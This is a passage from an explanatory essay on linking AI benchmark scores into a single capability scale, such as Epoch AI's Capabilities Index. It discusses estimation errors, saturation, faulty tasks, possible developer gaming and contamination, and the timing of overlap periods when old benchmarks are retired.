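Vals AI ran GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and measured 82.6%. The estimate from Anthropic's scores is almost exactly right, while the one from Vals AI's own scores is about 12 points too low. Luck played a large part in the accurate estimate, because it uses a line through only two models, both from one company, and extends it below both of them. Linking can also magnify differences between harnesses. The two testers' scores for the linking models differ by at most 5.6 points, but this moved the estimate for GPT-5.5 by about twice as much.

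### A scale built from 38 benchmarks

With more data, these errors can partly cancel out. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the same logistic model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. To ensure enough overlap between benchmarks, Ho and colleagues excluded models with scores on three or fewer.

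A program then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

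This trend was fairly robust. When Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random each time, nearly all the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. They also checked the scale against METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Capability on the linked scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone. SWE-bench Verified scores alone predicted it less well than a simple average. The linked scale is therefore probably better than any single old benchmark for following progress over several years.

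Epoch AI keeps a version of the scale up to date as its Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results for each model. According to a reply in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index includes GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande because they connect today's models with earlier ones. Developers had dropped all four from their launch announcements, but no new benchmark can replace them in this role because so many older models were tested on them.

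People who want to keep old benchmarks can cite this as a reason to archive the tests and their results, but not to keep advertising new scores on them. Linking also weakens their main argument, because it preserves the long-term trend without requiring every new model to be run on an exhausted test. It most helps supporters of a formal deprecated status, who can tell users to stop running a benchmark without telling them to give up the trend.

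### Where a linked scale goes wrong

A single number for capability is a simplification that can mispredict coding scores. Ho and colleagues' model overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and underestimated that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they take as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on coding. A link that relied on Claude models would build their coding strength into its estimates for other developers' models, which may partly explain the problem with the GPT-5.5 estimate above.

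*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a later reconstruction of the index, found four separate abilities in the data. They include agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks by itself, and "Legacy QA". The Legacy QA result suggests that older question-and-answer tests measure a separate ability. If so, a link from MMLU to a modern coding test connects tests of different abilities, and a coding score estimated this way for an old model means little. Linking is safest between benchmarks that test the same skill, such as two versions of SWE-bench.

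Faulty tasks cause a different error because the formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. Suppose that 15% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and a model scores 80%. The model has solved 80 of every 85 solvable tasks, which puts its capability 2.8 units above the benchmark's difficulty if the slope is 1. Using the raw 80% score in the formula puts it only 1.4 units above. An audit like OpenAI's is therefore useful even after a benchmark is retired, because analysts can use it to correct the maximum score in the formula.

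Ho and colleagues also looked for signs of gaming. They compared benchmarks that a leading developer had reported at least once with benchmarks that none had reported, using only tests from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported tests, equal to about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant. It is reassuring about the overall trend but provides little evidence about any particular model. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed moderate gaming, and it could not have detected a leak that affected both groups.

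The scale can also change, because Epoch AI fits all the data together and a model's value may move slightly when new results arrive for other models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Anthropic calculates its own index with internal as well as public benchmarks, so its values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The article gives the trend before Claude Mythos Preview as 15.7 points a year, based on Anthropic's April figures. According to a reader's comment on the article, the system card for Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, put it at about 13.6. Anthropic may have used different models or a different method for the two fits. A linked score therefore needs a version and a date, just as an ordinary benchmark score does.

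Pretraining loss is one long-running measure that does not depend on any benchmark. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and the text used for the measurement must stay out of the training data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, but developers rarely publish this measure. It also omits the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it cannot replace a series of coding scores.

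### Why the overlap has to come early

All these links get weaker as the old benchmark approaches its ceiling. With a slope of 1, the difference between scores of 90% and 91% corresponds to 0.12 units of capability. The difference between 98% and 99% corresponds to 0.70, about six times as much. On a test of 500 tasks, one percentage point is five tasks, so a few wrong answer keys or lucky guesses can change the estimate substantially. Epoch AI accounts for this by calculating a model's capability in a particular field only if the model scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

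When most models score close to zero on a new benchmark, the data come from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. A good time to run both the old and new tests is therefore after models start scoring well above zero on the new one and before they saturate the old one.

That period can be short. The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 points in five months, reaching 93.9% in April 2026. A 12-week overlap like SPEC's would have fitted if it had begun with OpenAI's notice in February, but not if the organisers had waited until Vals AI declared the benchmark saturated in September. Contamination shortens it further, because once some developers have trained on the answers, the score of any later model used to link the old and new benchmarks is open to doubt.

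Early notice, given while a benchmark can still rank the leading models, leaves time to collect scores on both it and its successor. This favours a formal status that maintainers can assign in stages. When they release a benchmark, they could announce that the period of reporting both scores will start when the best model reaches, say, 80%. In the first notice, they would name the proposed successor and ask developers to report both scores until a fixed date, after which the old benchmark would move to legacy use.

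Starting early also leaves time to find faults in the successor. SWE-bench Pro had more broken tasks than the benchmark it replaced, and those tasks affect any link between the two benchmarks' scores. If the testers have kept each model's result on every task, they can exclude the broken tasks and recalculate the link without running the models again.
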